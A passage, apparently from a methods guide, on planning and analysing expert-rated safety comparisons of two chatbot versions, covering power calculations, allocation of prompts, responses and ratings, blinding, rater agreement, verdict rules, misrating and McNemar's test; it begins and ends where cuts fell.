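Here *δ* is the difference sought, and *ω*² is the variance of the true gap between the models across questions. The two *σ*² terms are each model's variance between repeated answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. With a single safe or unsafe verdict per version, the three variances sum to *q* − *d*², so the formula nearly matches the one for superiority. It gives 80 prompts instead of 85 for the example above because it doesn't use the slightly larger variance that applies when the versions are equally safe.

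Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He sets *ω*², the variance of the difference between the two models' scores, to 1/9, but his own assumptions give 1/12. He assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. This correction lowers the number of questions to about 727. The calculation also assumes that repeated answers add no noise, which would not be true of one yes-or-no verdict per response. Adding Miller's own estimate of that noise, a variance of 1/6 for each model, raises the corrected number to about 3,600. Both corrected numbers still support his broader point that detecting a 3-point difference takes a very large test.

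### Four sources of uncertainty

Splitting the variance of the estimated difference into parts helps in deciding whether to spend money on prompts, responses or experts. Suppose each version gives *k* responses to each of *n* prompts, and each response gets *j* ratings. Suppose also that a panel of *r* experts shares the work evenly, with the same experts rating both versions' responses to a prompt. The outcome here is the share of ratings that are "unsafe", which is simpler to analyse than a majority verdict.

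| Source of variance | Divided by | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The true gap between the versions varies from prompt to prompt | *n* | More prompts |
| A version responds differently to the same prompt each time | *n* × *k* | More prompts, or more responses to each |
| Experts disagree about a particular response | *n* × *k* × *j* | More prompts, responses or ratings |
| Some experts tend to favour one version | *r* | More experts |

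An expert who is equally strict with both versions doesn't affect the difference between their scores, but one who favours the new version for its warmer tone shifts that difference however many prompts there are. If experts' leanings towards one version have a standard deviation of 6 points, then with three experts these leanings alone produce a standard error of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points.

A pilot can supply the variances if it includes some prompts that each version answers more than once and some responses that several experts rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this approach for choosing automated judges, and psychologists have long used it to plan studies with human raters. They estimate each variance from the pilot and divide it by the relevant sample sizes in the proposed design to predict the standard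 error. A tiny pilot will give only rough estimates of the variances and the standard error.

### More prompts or more ratings

Take a set on which each version gives one response per prompt. The variance due to prompts and responses together is 0.15, and the variance due to individual ratings is 0.30. These round numbers would suit a very hard set, where experts call about 40% of each version's responses unsafe. Leaving aside experts who favour one version, the standard error is √((0.15 + 0.30/*j*)/*n*):

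| Prompts | Ratings per response | Total ratings | Standard error (points) | Power for a true 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 8.7 | 21% |
| 60 | 3 | 360 | 6.5 | 34% |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 60 | Unlimited | – | 5.0 | 52% |
| 120 | 3 | 720 | 4.6 | 59% |
| 180 | 1 | 360 | 5.0 | 52% |

With 60 prompts and one response to each, the standard error stays at or above 5.0 points however many ratings are collected. Using 120 prompts with three ratings per response lowers it to 4.6, and takes 480 fewer ratings than using 60 prompts with ten ratings per response. Spreading 360 ratings over 180 prompts gives the same precision as unlimited ratings on 60 prompts. If the three experts' leanings also vary by 6 points, the standard error with three ratings per response rises from 6.5 to 7.3 for 60 prompts and from 4.6 to 5.7 for 120.

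Psychologists face the same ceiling when a sample of people responds to a sample of pictures or words. As they add participants, power approaches a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low if there are few of them. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that researchers who repeat a study should use new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants. In a safety evaluation, the prompts are the stimuli and the experts are the participants. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a similar limit for ratings of 200 dialogues by about five people each. Extra raters made the average scores more reliable, but the gains shrank quickly and could not make up for dialogues that barely differed on the quality being rated.

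Writing prompts costs money too. For the variances in this example, the cheapest design sets the number of ratings per response to the square root of the ratio of prompt cost to rating cost. Three ratings per response are therefore best if a prompt costs as much as nine ratings, which is more than two and a half hours of a clinician's time at the earlier estimate of 18 minutes a rating. Most prompts are quicker to write, so it is usually better to have more prompts and only one or two ratings per response. Evaluators still need several ratings on at least some of the responses to measure how much the experts disagree.

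*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports many ratings of very few items. Fifteen counselling experts judged 18 simulated counselling sessions, six from each of three AI counsellors, and gave 162 ratings on each of five outcomes. The researchers used the sessions and ratings they had, without calculating a sample size beforehand. Single ratings were unreliable, with real differences between sessions explaining only 20–26% of the variance in ratings on four outcomes and 3% on the fifth. Averaging over the panel raised these figures to 79–84% and 30%.

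That was enough to detect a large effect. Giving one counsellor more structured instructions raised its overall score by 0.80 on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16). But each counsellor had only one session with each client profile, so more ratings of those sessions could not have shown how much the scores would change if the counsellors ran them again. Kiuchi and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to the sessions they tested.

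### Studies that recommend more ratings per item

Several papers seem to give the opposite advice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that with a fixed budget it can be better to collect as many as 100. They fitted a simulation to real rating datasets and created two artificial models, one that reproduced the human ratings and one that distorted them slightly. Then they measured how much data they needed to tell the models apart.

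The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the metric. One metric was the average absolute gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean on each item. It needed at least 25 ratings per item to give a significant result, even with 1,000 items. Another metric counted the items on which one model came closer to the human mean than the other, and it worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item.

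Absolute gaps need many ratings because a random error in either direction can make two matching averages look different, so the errors don't cancel out. Errors do cancel when evaluators average safe and unsafe ratings over many prompts, so the case for large panels is much weaker when comparing unsafe rates. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) also found that the best split between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the measure. In every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

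When a majority vote decides whether a response is unsafe, changing the number of raters changes the unsafe rate itself as well as its precision. Suppose 40% of all qualified experts would call a certain response unsafe. One randomly chosen expert would call it unsafe 40% of the time, but the majority of a randomly chosen panel would do so 35% of the time with three experts and 27% of the time with nine. Both versions therefore need the same number of ratings per response, and the plan should fix that number before rating starts.

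Homan and colleagues' simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of dropping that assumption. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 simulated ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation left out who gave each rating and 0.045 when it included this. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same raters worked through batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500. A power calculation that doesn't account for shared raters is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

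### Several responses to each prompt

Wang measured how much of the noise in a comparison comes from the choice of questions and how much from models answering the same question differently each time. The second source was larger on most tests. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software repairs.

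Averaging several answers per question makes a test much more sensitive when most of the noise comes from differences between answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical comparison needs a gap of about 12 points to be significant if it ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5 (or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance).

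This is compatible with a small number of prompts limiting power. In the table above, the variance of 0.15 included variation between both prompts and responses, because each version answered each prompt only once. Suppose that, in line with Wang's finding, 0.05 of it comes from prompts and 0.10 from responses. With a single response from each version to each of 60 prompts, the standard error is still 5.0 points even with unlimited ratings. Unlimited responses reduce it only to √(0.05/60), or 2.9 points. This minimum still depends on the number of prompts, but it is lower than it seemed because some of the apparent variation between prompts was variation between responses.

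Wang's tests had automatic marking, so extra answers cost little. In an expert-rated evaluation, somebody has to rate each extra response. Here are three ways to spend 600 ratings, using the same variances:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt from each version | Ratings per response | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |

New prompts help most, but if the developer can't get more, having experts rate new responses is better than having them rate the same response again. It is uncertain how far Wang's pattern applies to conversations about psychosis or suicide, since all the data came from tests with correct answers, and a model may be more consistent in its safety behaviour than in its mathematics. The pattern also depends on temperature. On one programming test, the choice of questions became the larger source of noise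 when a low temperature made the models' answers less varied.

### Power by simulation

When an evaluation combines related prompts, shared raters and majority verdicts, power is easier to estimate by simulation than by formula. The evaluators write down assumptions about how often each version is unsafe, how much scenarios differ and how often experts disagree. They then generate an artificial set of ratings from these assumptions, apply the planned analysis to it, and repeat the process several thousand times. The estimated power is the share of artificial evaluations that supported the claim.

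For the invented evaluation, suppose each of 60 independent prompts has a 20% chance that only the old version is unsafe and a 5% chance that only the new one is. An exact test, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation, would have about 58% power. The formula gave 65% because it uses the normal approximation, which is inaccurate with only about 15 discordant prompts.

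Evaluators should also run the simulation with no true difference, to check that the analysis rarely produces a false positive. It also helps to try several sets of assumptions, including pessimistic ones about how much experts disagree. Ten thousand repetitions will estimate the power to within about one percentage point under each set of assumptions, but the estimate can still be wrong if the assumptions are.

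### Power calculated from the observed result

After an inconclusive result, people sometimes recalculate the power using the difference they observed. This "observed power" adds no information because it follows directly from the p-value, so reporting that a non-significant result had low observed power only repeats that it was non-significant. For an ordinary two-sided test at 5%, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%. In the earlier example of two trials that both found a difference of 3, the p-value of 0.13 corresponds to 32% and the p-value of 0.003 to 85%.

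Calculating power from the observed effect can also make a positive result look better supported than it is. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate names for groups of related words without knowing whether a language model or a person had written them. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the names written by people. The researchers then simulated the study using the effect they had observed, found power above 99%, and concluded that the study was well powered for this comparison.

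The intervals are more informative than observed power. The main analysis estimated an odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of the model's names (95% interval 1.23 to 4.01), and a simpler analysis estimated an advantage of 0.47 points (interval 0.28 to 0.65). Observed power is roughly 80% for the main result and more than 99% for the simpler one. The advantage is probably real, but the power figures add no evidence for it.

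The 65% power calculated for the invented evaluation is meaningful if the developer chose the 15-point difference beforehand because a change of that size would matter. If the 15 points came from the results, the 65% would be observed power, which adds no information to those results. Once the results are in, the confidence interval better shows which differences the evaluation can rule out.

### When the required number is out of reach

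A developer limited to 60 prompts can instead calculate what difference it could detect. If 25% of prompts are discordant, 60 prompts give 80% power to detect a true difference of about 18 points, or about 25 points if the design effect is 2. If the old version fails on 30% of prompts, the new version would have to eliminate most of those failures to produce a difference that large. A smaller improvement would probably leave the comparison inconclusive.

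A team may be able to learn more from the same budget. The cheapest changes are to move ratings from responses that already have several to new prompts, and to base those prompts on new scenarios. Harder prompts can help, since a version that never fails on the old prompts can't improve on them, but the result then applies only to hard prompts. A graded scale can also provide more information than a safe or unsafe verdict, if experts use it consistently. Wang makes a similar suggestion for small tests of difficult tasks, where a single pass or fail leaves out most of what the model did. An automated judge could provide cheaper ratings, but would introduce errors of its own.

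The developer could also limit its claim to the 60 prompts tested. If they are reconstructions of real incidents, it may mainly want to know whether the new version handles those incidents better. Variation between prompts then no longer counts as uncertainty, and collecting several responses to each prompt can give a fairly precise answer. With five responses per prompt, one rating per response and the variances used above, the standard error would be 3.7 points instead of 4.7.

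If the evaluation is still too small to reliably detect a difference between the versions, it can be worth running anyway. It may reveal a dangerous response that nobody expected, and its results can help to plan a larger evaluation. But a statistically significant difference in such a small evaluation tends to be larger than the true difference.

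## Collecting expert ratings that can be compared across versions

Adding prompts makes an estimate more precise, but it can't fix a comparison in which the experts judged the two versions by different standards. The developer has to keep the standards consistent when it collects the ratings.

### The same prompts and a written rubric

Both versions should answer the same prompts under the same settings, including any hidden instructions the product adds. Otherwise, one version can look safer just because its prompts were easier.

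The experts also need a written rubric that says what makes a response unsafe, preferably with examples close to the line. Even a detailed rubric can be read in different ways. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had descriptions of every point on each scale and a 90-minute practice session. On one factor, how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. This psychiatrist later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist only required that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the strict one scored 163 at 2. One more sentence in the rubric, specifying which standard to use, could have removed most of that gap.

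A rubric should also state which end of the scale is good. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but when reporting their results they interpret high scores on the two harm factors as more harm. The strictest psychiatrist gave average scores above 4.7 on both, which could mean either almost harmless or extremely harmful.

Narrow yes-or-no criteria avoid that problem and may be easier to apply consistently. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, raters using criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write reached substantial agreement. Those raters weren't clinicians, so they may have followed the criteria more closely than experts with their own views would.

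Practice ratings show whether experts understand the rubric. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters had to reach at least 80% agreement with expert scores on practice items before rating the real responses. Kiuchi and colleagues skipped this step, arguing that it would be hard to assemble and train a dedicated rating team for every study. A developer that wants to count violations of a fixed safety standard should still include practice ratings.

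### Random order, hidden versions and shared raters

Experts can become stricter or more tired as they work. If they rate all the old version's responses first, that change will look like a difference between the versions. Each expert should therefore get the responses in their own random order, with both versions mixed together and the two responses to each prompt far apart.

The experts shouldn't know which version wrote a response. The best evidence that this precaution, called blinding, matters comes from medical trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessment within 83 trials. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, multiplying the odds ratio for a bad outcome by about 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92). For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgement, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design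 Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a larger bias, a factor of 0.64, though with a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96). If two chatbot versions were both unsafe on 30% of prompts, a factor of 0.86 would make the new one appear unsafe on 27%, and a factor of 0.64 would make it appear unsafe on 22%.

Clinicians who rate chatbots may care less about the result than doctors who are testing a treatment, so the bias could be smaller. But *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings reflected their expectations about AI models more than the models' performance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, asks researchers to state who assessed harms and whether they were blinded. A report on a chatbot's safety should include the same information.

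Raters may be able to recognise a version even when its name is hidden. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) displayed every system's answers in an identical format, randomised their positions and kept the systems' identities hidden during the analysis. It treated the results with citations as secondary, because the choice of sources could reveal which system had written an answer. Kiuchi and colleagues labelled their three AI counsellors Moon, Star and Sun and showed them in random order, but each counsellor kept the same label throughout, so an expert could carry an opinion of Moon over to the next client. New labels for every prompt would prevent this.

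Every expert should also rate both versions. If an expert who calls 40% of responses unsafe rated only the old version, and one who calls 20% unsafe rated only the new one, the new version would appear 20 percentage points safer even if the two were identical. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured the benefit by simulating studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They estimated the probability that a repeat of a study would confirm the direction of every significant difference in the original. For English to German, giving all the translations of a text to the same rater roughly doubled that probability compared with assigning translations without restriction.

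### Why last year's ratings can't be reused

A developer that already has ratings of the old version from an earlier release can halve the cost by collecting ratings only for the new one. Suppose last year's panel found the old version unsafe on 18 of 60 prompts, and this year's panel finds the new version unsafe on 9. The measured unsafe rate has fallen by 15 points. If this year's panel would have found the old version unsafe on only 12 prompts, the change of model accounts for 5 of those points and the change of panel for the other 10. The developer can't separate the two effects, because nobody rated both versions by the same standard.

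Keeping the same experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because raters can change how they interpret and apply scoring criteria. Exam boards call this "rater drift" (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*). The US national school assessment, NAEP, checks for drift by giving current scorers some answers from an earlier year and comparing the new scores with the old.

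A small safety evaluation, unlike NAEP, has few enough responses to rate them all again. The developer can mix the old version's stored responses in with the new ones. Rating 60 responses again, with three ratings each, would cost about $5,300 at the earlier estimate of $29.50 a rating.

If the developer re-rates only some of the old responses, its choice of responses can make the panel's standards appear to have changed when they haven't. Suppose the panel's standards are the same, but its judgements are slightly inconsistent. It confirms 70% of last year's unsafe verdicts and changes 13% of the safe ones to unsafe. Over all 60 responses, these changes cancel out and the number of unsafe verdicts stays at 18. But if the developer re-rates the 18 unsafe responses and only 18 of the safe ones, the number falls from 18 to about 15, and the panel wrongly appears to have become more lenient.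 Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the usual paired analysis of such a sample can be seriously biased, and recommend analysing each original score category separately.

### Separate ratings or side-by-side preferences

Experts can see both versions' responses together and choose the better one, instead of rating each response separately. This can reveal small differences that a safe or unsafe rating would miss, but it can't show how often either version gives unsafe responses.

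In the invented evaluation, both versions were safe on 39 prompts and both were unsafe on 6. Experts asked for a preference would have to choose on those 45 prompts too, and might pick the warmer response. If they preferred the new version on 30 of them, and on the 12 where only the old version was unsafe, the new version would win on 42 of 60 prompts, or 70%. It could also win 70% if both versions were always safe or both were always unsafe.

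Separate ratings are more flexible than preferences because they can be converted into preferences later. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) did this by comparing separate scores and counting equal scores as ties. A developer cannot calculate an unsafe rate from preferences alone. A developer that wants both can ask the experts for preferences after they finish their separate ratings.

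### The diabetes counselling study

Experts may still recognise a version by the length, tone or formatting of its responses. Blinding failed badly in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026). That study compared a chatbot with clinicians, but two versions of a chatbot can also differ in style.

The researchers built 12 cases from real glucose-monitor recordings and invented patient descriptions. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each answered 12 questions about each of two cases, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. Each of the 288 responses then received ratings from three of the clinicians, none of whom had written it, for a total of 864 ratings. The raters scored six aspects of quality from 1 to 5, flagged safety concerns and guessed whether a clinician or an AI had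 written the response.

The chatbot averaged 4.37 for quality and the clinicians 3.58, an estimated difference of 0.78 points (95% interval 0.69 to 0.87). The gap was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points. Safety flags were almost equally common:

| Safety concern | Ratings of clinicians' responses | Ratings of chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 387 (89.6%) | 389 (90.1%) |
| Minor | 42 (9.7%) | 40 (9.3%) |
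| Major | 3 (0.7%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Total | 432 | 432 |

The raters identified the source correctly in 697 of the 864 ratings (80.7%), wrongly in 100, and were unsure in 67. They were right in 87.5% of their definite guesses. Length was an obvious clue, since the chatbot's responses averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Guo and colleagues found no evidence that length explained the overall quality gap, but raters could also have recognised the chatbot's structure and tone. Guo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out bias. The chatbot probably did write answers that these clinicians preferred, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

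The flag rates are not enough to establish that the chatbot was as safe as the clinicians. A simple interval for the difference in flag rates runs from −4.5 to +3.6 points if all 864 ratings are independent. If the three ratings of each response add no information beyond a single rating, the interval runs from about −7 to +6.5, so a 5-point worsening can't be ruled out. The reasons for the flags may also have differed between the two. Clinicians explained only 23 flags, but 20 of those explanations were about the chatbot, and 13 of these concerned whether a patient qualified for a type of diabetes drug under National Health Service rules.

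### Testing whether blinding worked

Developers can check whether blinding worked by asking the experts to guess which version wrote each response. It is better to ask after they have finished rating, because asking on every rating form encourages them to think about which version they are reading as they judge.

One measure is the Bang index, which is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each source. "Not sure" counts as neither. Random guessing gives an index near 0, and 1 means every guess was correct. Guo and colleagues' figures give an average of 0.69 over the two sources. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) calculated values of only 0.07 and 0.09 for a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made an initial interpretation.

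Guesses about both sources are needed to judge whether blinding worked. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe, patients could hardly tell real acupuncture from the sham treatment. All 42 who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham also thought it was real. Looking only at the first group would have suggested that blinding had failed completely.

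Experts can also guess correctly which version wrote a response because one version is safer. In the invented evaluation, an expert who attributed every unsafe response to the old version and every safe one to the new version would be right on 69 of 120 responses, or 57.5%, without recognising either version's style. Comparing guesses only among responses with the same verdict removes most of this effect. If the experts can still tell the versions apart, the developer should report that rather than rewrite the responses to hide their style, because the experts would then be rating text that neither version produced.

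### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which two experts give the same rating. It can look high even when the experts agree little more than chance would produce, because two people who call most responses safe will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the experts' ratings were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

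Two experts who each call 30% of responses unsafe would, by chance, both say "unsafe" on 9% of responses (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "safe" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for an expected agreement of 58%. If they agree on 74%, the middle of the range OpenAI reported for its clinicians, kappa is (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. When one of them calls a response unsafe, the other agrees only 57% of the time. At the same 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each expert called half the responses unsafe and 0.19 if each called 20% unsafe.

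*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of 100 counselling dialogues with those of two experts. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. NCES, the US agency responsible for NAEP, expects kappa above 0.7 for answers scored on a two- or three-point scale. Kappa is also imprecise in small evaluations. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items, and kappa on one measure was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

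Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two experts above, alpha is also about 0.38. A negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. In Jafari and colleagues' study, alpha was −0.20 for the psychiatrists' ratings on the chatbots' limits.

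Evaluators should report rater agreement separately for each version. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed more about some models than others, and that the factors they disagreed on varied by model, so experts who agree about the old version may not agree about the new one.

### Turning several ratings into one verdict

The invented evaluation uses a majority vote of three experts. Suppose their ratings were distributed like this:

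| Experts who rated the response unsafe | Old version's responses | New version's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose also that experts could mark an unsafe rating as severe, and that a lone expert did so for 3 of the old version's responses and 4 of the new version's. Different rules then give different results from the same ratings:

| A response is unsafe if | Old version | New version | Difference (points) | Relative fall |
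|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three experts say so | 7 (11.7%) | 3 (5.0%) | −6.7 | 57% |
| A majority say so | 18 (30.0%) | 9 (15.0%) | −15.0 | 50% |
| A majority say so, or one expert calls it severe | 21 (35.0%) | 13 (21.7%) | −13.3 | 38% |
| Any expert says so | 30 (50.0%) | 24 (40.0%) | −10.0 | 20% |

A developer could therefore announce anything from 20% to 57% fewer unsafe responses, so the plan should fix the rule in advance.

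Majority voting limits the effect of one expert's mistake, but it can overrule the only expert who noticed a danger. Counting a response as unsafe if any expert flags it as severe is reasonable when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. However, this rule raises the measured unsafe rate, and the increase grows with the size of the panel. If each expert independently gives a severe flag to 2% of acceptable responses, a panel of three will wrongly mark about 6% of them as unsafe, and a panel of ten about 18%.

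In adjudication, another expert or a discussion settles the cases where raters disagree. The panel here split on 44 of the 120 responses, and depending on how the adjudicator decides them, the old version's unsafe rate could be anywhere from 12% to 50%. The adjudicator therefore needs to be blinded too, and to judge both versions' responses in the same batch. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* cautions that third readings can make exam scores less comparable, because only some answers get the extra scrutiny.

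### Disagreements that aren't mistakes

Combining ratings makes most sense when experts are trying to apply the same standard and sometimes make mistakes. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and found that they had different priorities. One looked first for direct harm. Another worried that a cold but harmless response would stop someone from seeking help, and a third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most about some of the gravest subjects, including hallucinations and suicide.

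With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common these views are, but it does show that experts may still disagree after training and that their average rating can reflect a standard none of them holds. A developer can set one standard in the rubric and say so, or let the experts use their own and report each expert's results. Suppose the strictest expert in the invented evaluation found the old version unsafe on 26 prompts and the new one on 17, while the other two experts' counts fell from 17 to 11 and from 12 to 8. All three would have found an improvement, ranging from 7 to 15 percentage points. If one had found the new version less safe, reporting only the majority verdict would have hidden a disagreement that readers should know about.

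### How misrating shrinks a difference

Experts also make mistakes, and agreement doesn't rule them out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. A panel can also agree and be wrong if every expert overlooks the same danger.

Suppose the true unsafe rates are 30% and 15%, and the panel correctly identifies 80% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones. It misses some unsafe responses from each version and wrongly condemns some safe ones:

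| Version | True unsafe rate | Unsafe responses identified | Safe responses condemned | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| New | 15% | 12% | 8.5% | 20.5% |

The true fall of 15 points appears as 10.5. When the panel's error rates are the same for both versions, the observed difference is the true difference times a multiplier, which is the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1. Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. If the panel rated at random, it would be 0, and any two versions would look equally safe.

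This makes superiority harder to show. Random errors also raise the share of discordant prompts from 25% to about 33% if the errors are independent. With the sample-size formula used earlier, 80% power would require about 235 prompts instead of 85.

In a non-inferiority test, the same errors can help a worse version pass. If the new version is truly 6 points worse, the observed difference will average 4.2 points, which is inside a 5-point margin. A version that is worse by exactly the margin should pass only 2.5% of the time. These errors raise that to about 4% when the standard error is 7.5 points, which is typical of 60 prompts, and to 32% when it is 1 point. A larger evaluation makes the problem worse because it measures the shrunken difference more precisely.

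Rating errors that differ between versions can even create a difference where none exists. If both versions are unsafe on 30% of prompts, but the panel identifies only 60% of the new one's unsafe responses because of their polished style, the new version will appear 6 points safer. This is another reason to take failed blinding seriously.

Planted responses can show how accurate the panel is. Exam boards already mix answers whose scores experts have agreed on into raters' work, and Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes using these answers to decide whether to retrain a rater or rescore that rater's work. A chatbot developer could plant 20 unsafe responses and 20 safe ones among the 120 real ones. The unsafe ones should include subtle failures in the style of the versions being tested, since experts would easily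 catch crude examples. Other experts should also have agreed that they are unsafe, so that raters aren't penalised for reasonable disagreement.

The plan should specify how many planted responses the panel must rate correctly before the developer can claim non-inferiority. If the panel identifies only 10 of the 20 planted unsafe responses, a finding of "no worse" has little value. Planted responses are less useful for correcting the estimated difference between versions, because 20 of them give only a rough estimate of the panel's accuracy. A panel that identifies 16 of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 80% on unsafe responses, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%.

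## Estimating the difference when both versions answer the same prompts

In the invented evaluation, the estimated difference is −15 percentage points whether the evaluators compare the two versions' totals or their results on each prompt. Only the prompt-by-prompt comparison takes into account how both versions did on the same prompt, and it usually gives a narrower interval.

All the calculations here treat the 60 prompts as independent, although they are related because they came in threes from 20 scenarios. The next section covers how much that matters.

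### Why the analysis uses per-prompt differences

Suppose first that the two versions had answered different sets of 60 prompts. If *p*₁ is the old version's unsafe rate and *p*₂ the new version's, the variance of the difference is the sum of two separate variances:

Unpaired variance = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*

With rates of 30% and 15%, this is (0.21 + 0.1275)/60, and its square root, the standard error, is 7.5 points. When both versions answer the same prompts, a third term appears:

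Paired variance = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*c*] / *n*

Here *c* is the covariance between the two versions' verdicts, which is the share of prompts on which both were unsafe minus the share expected if their failures were unrelated. Both were unsafe on 6 of 60 prompts, or 10%, and unrelated failures would coincide on 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5%, so *c* is 0.055. The paired variance is therefore (0.3375 − 0.11)/60, or 0.2275/60, and the standard error is about 6.2 points. Scoring each prompt −1, 0 or +1, as in the sample-size formula, gives the same standard error, because *q* − *d*² is 0.25 − 0.0225, or 0.2275.

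Pairing removes a third of the variance of the estimated difference. The textbook 95% interval for the difference runs from about −27 to −3 points with the paired standard error, and from about −30 to just below zero with the unpaired one.

The covariance reflects how much the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, so pairing would not reduce the standard error if their failures were unrelated. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores along with their standard errors, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error without the raw data. In the invented evaluation, the correlation is 0.34.

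### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the discordant prompts. If the two versions are equally safe, a discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either one. In the invented evaluation, 12 of the 15 discordant prompts favour the new version.

The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or 0.0176. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives the exact p-value of 0.035. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. The chance of exactly 3 heads is 0.014, and subtracting this from 0.035 gives a mid-p value of 0.021.

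The 45 prompts on which the versions agreed don't affect either p-value. With the same 15 discordant prompts in a set of 600, the p-values would be identical, but the estimated difference would be −1.5 points instead of −15. The p-value therefore can't replace the estimate and its interval. It also can't show non-inferiority, because the test compares the difference with zero, not with a non-inferiority margin.

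The two unsafe totals are not enough to calculate the p-value, because they leave open how many failures the versions shared. Each row of this table has 18 unsafe verdicts for the old version and 9 for the new:

| Both unsafe | Only old unsafe | Only new unsafe | Standard error (points) | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.002 |
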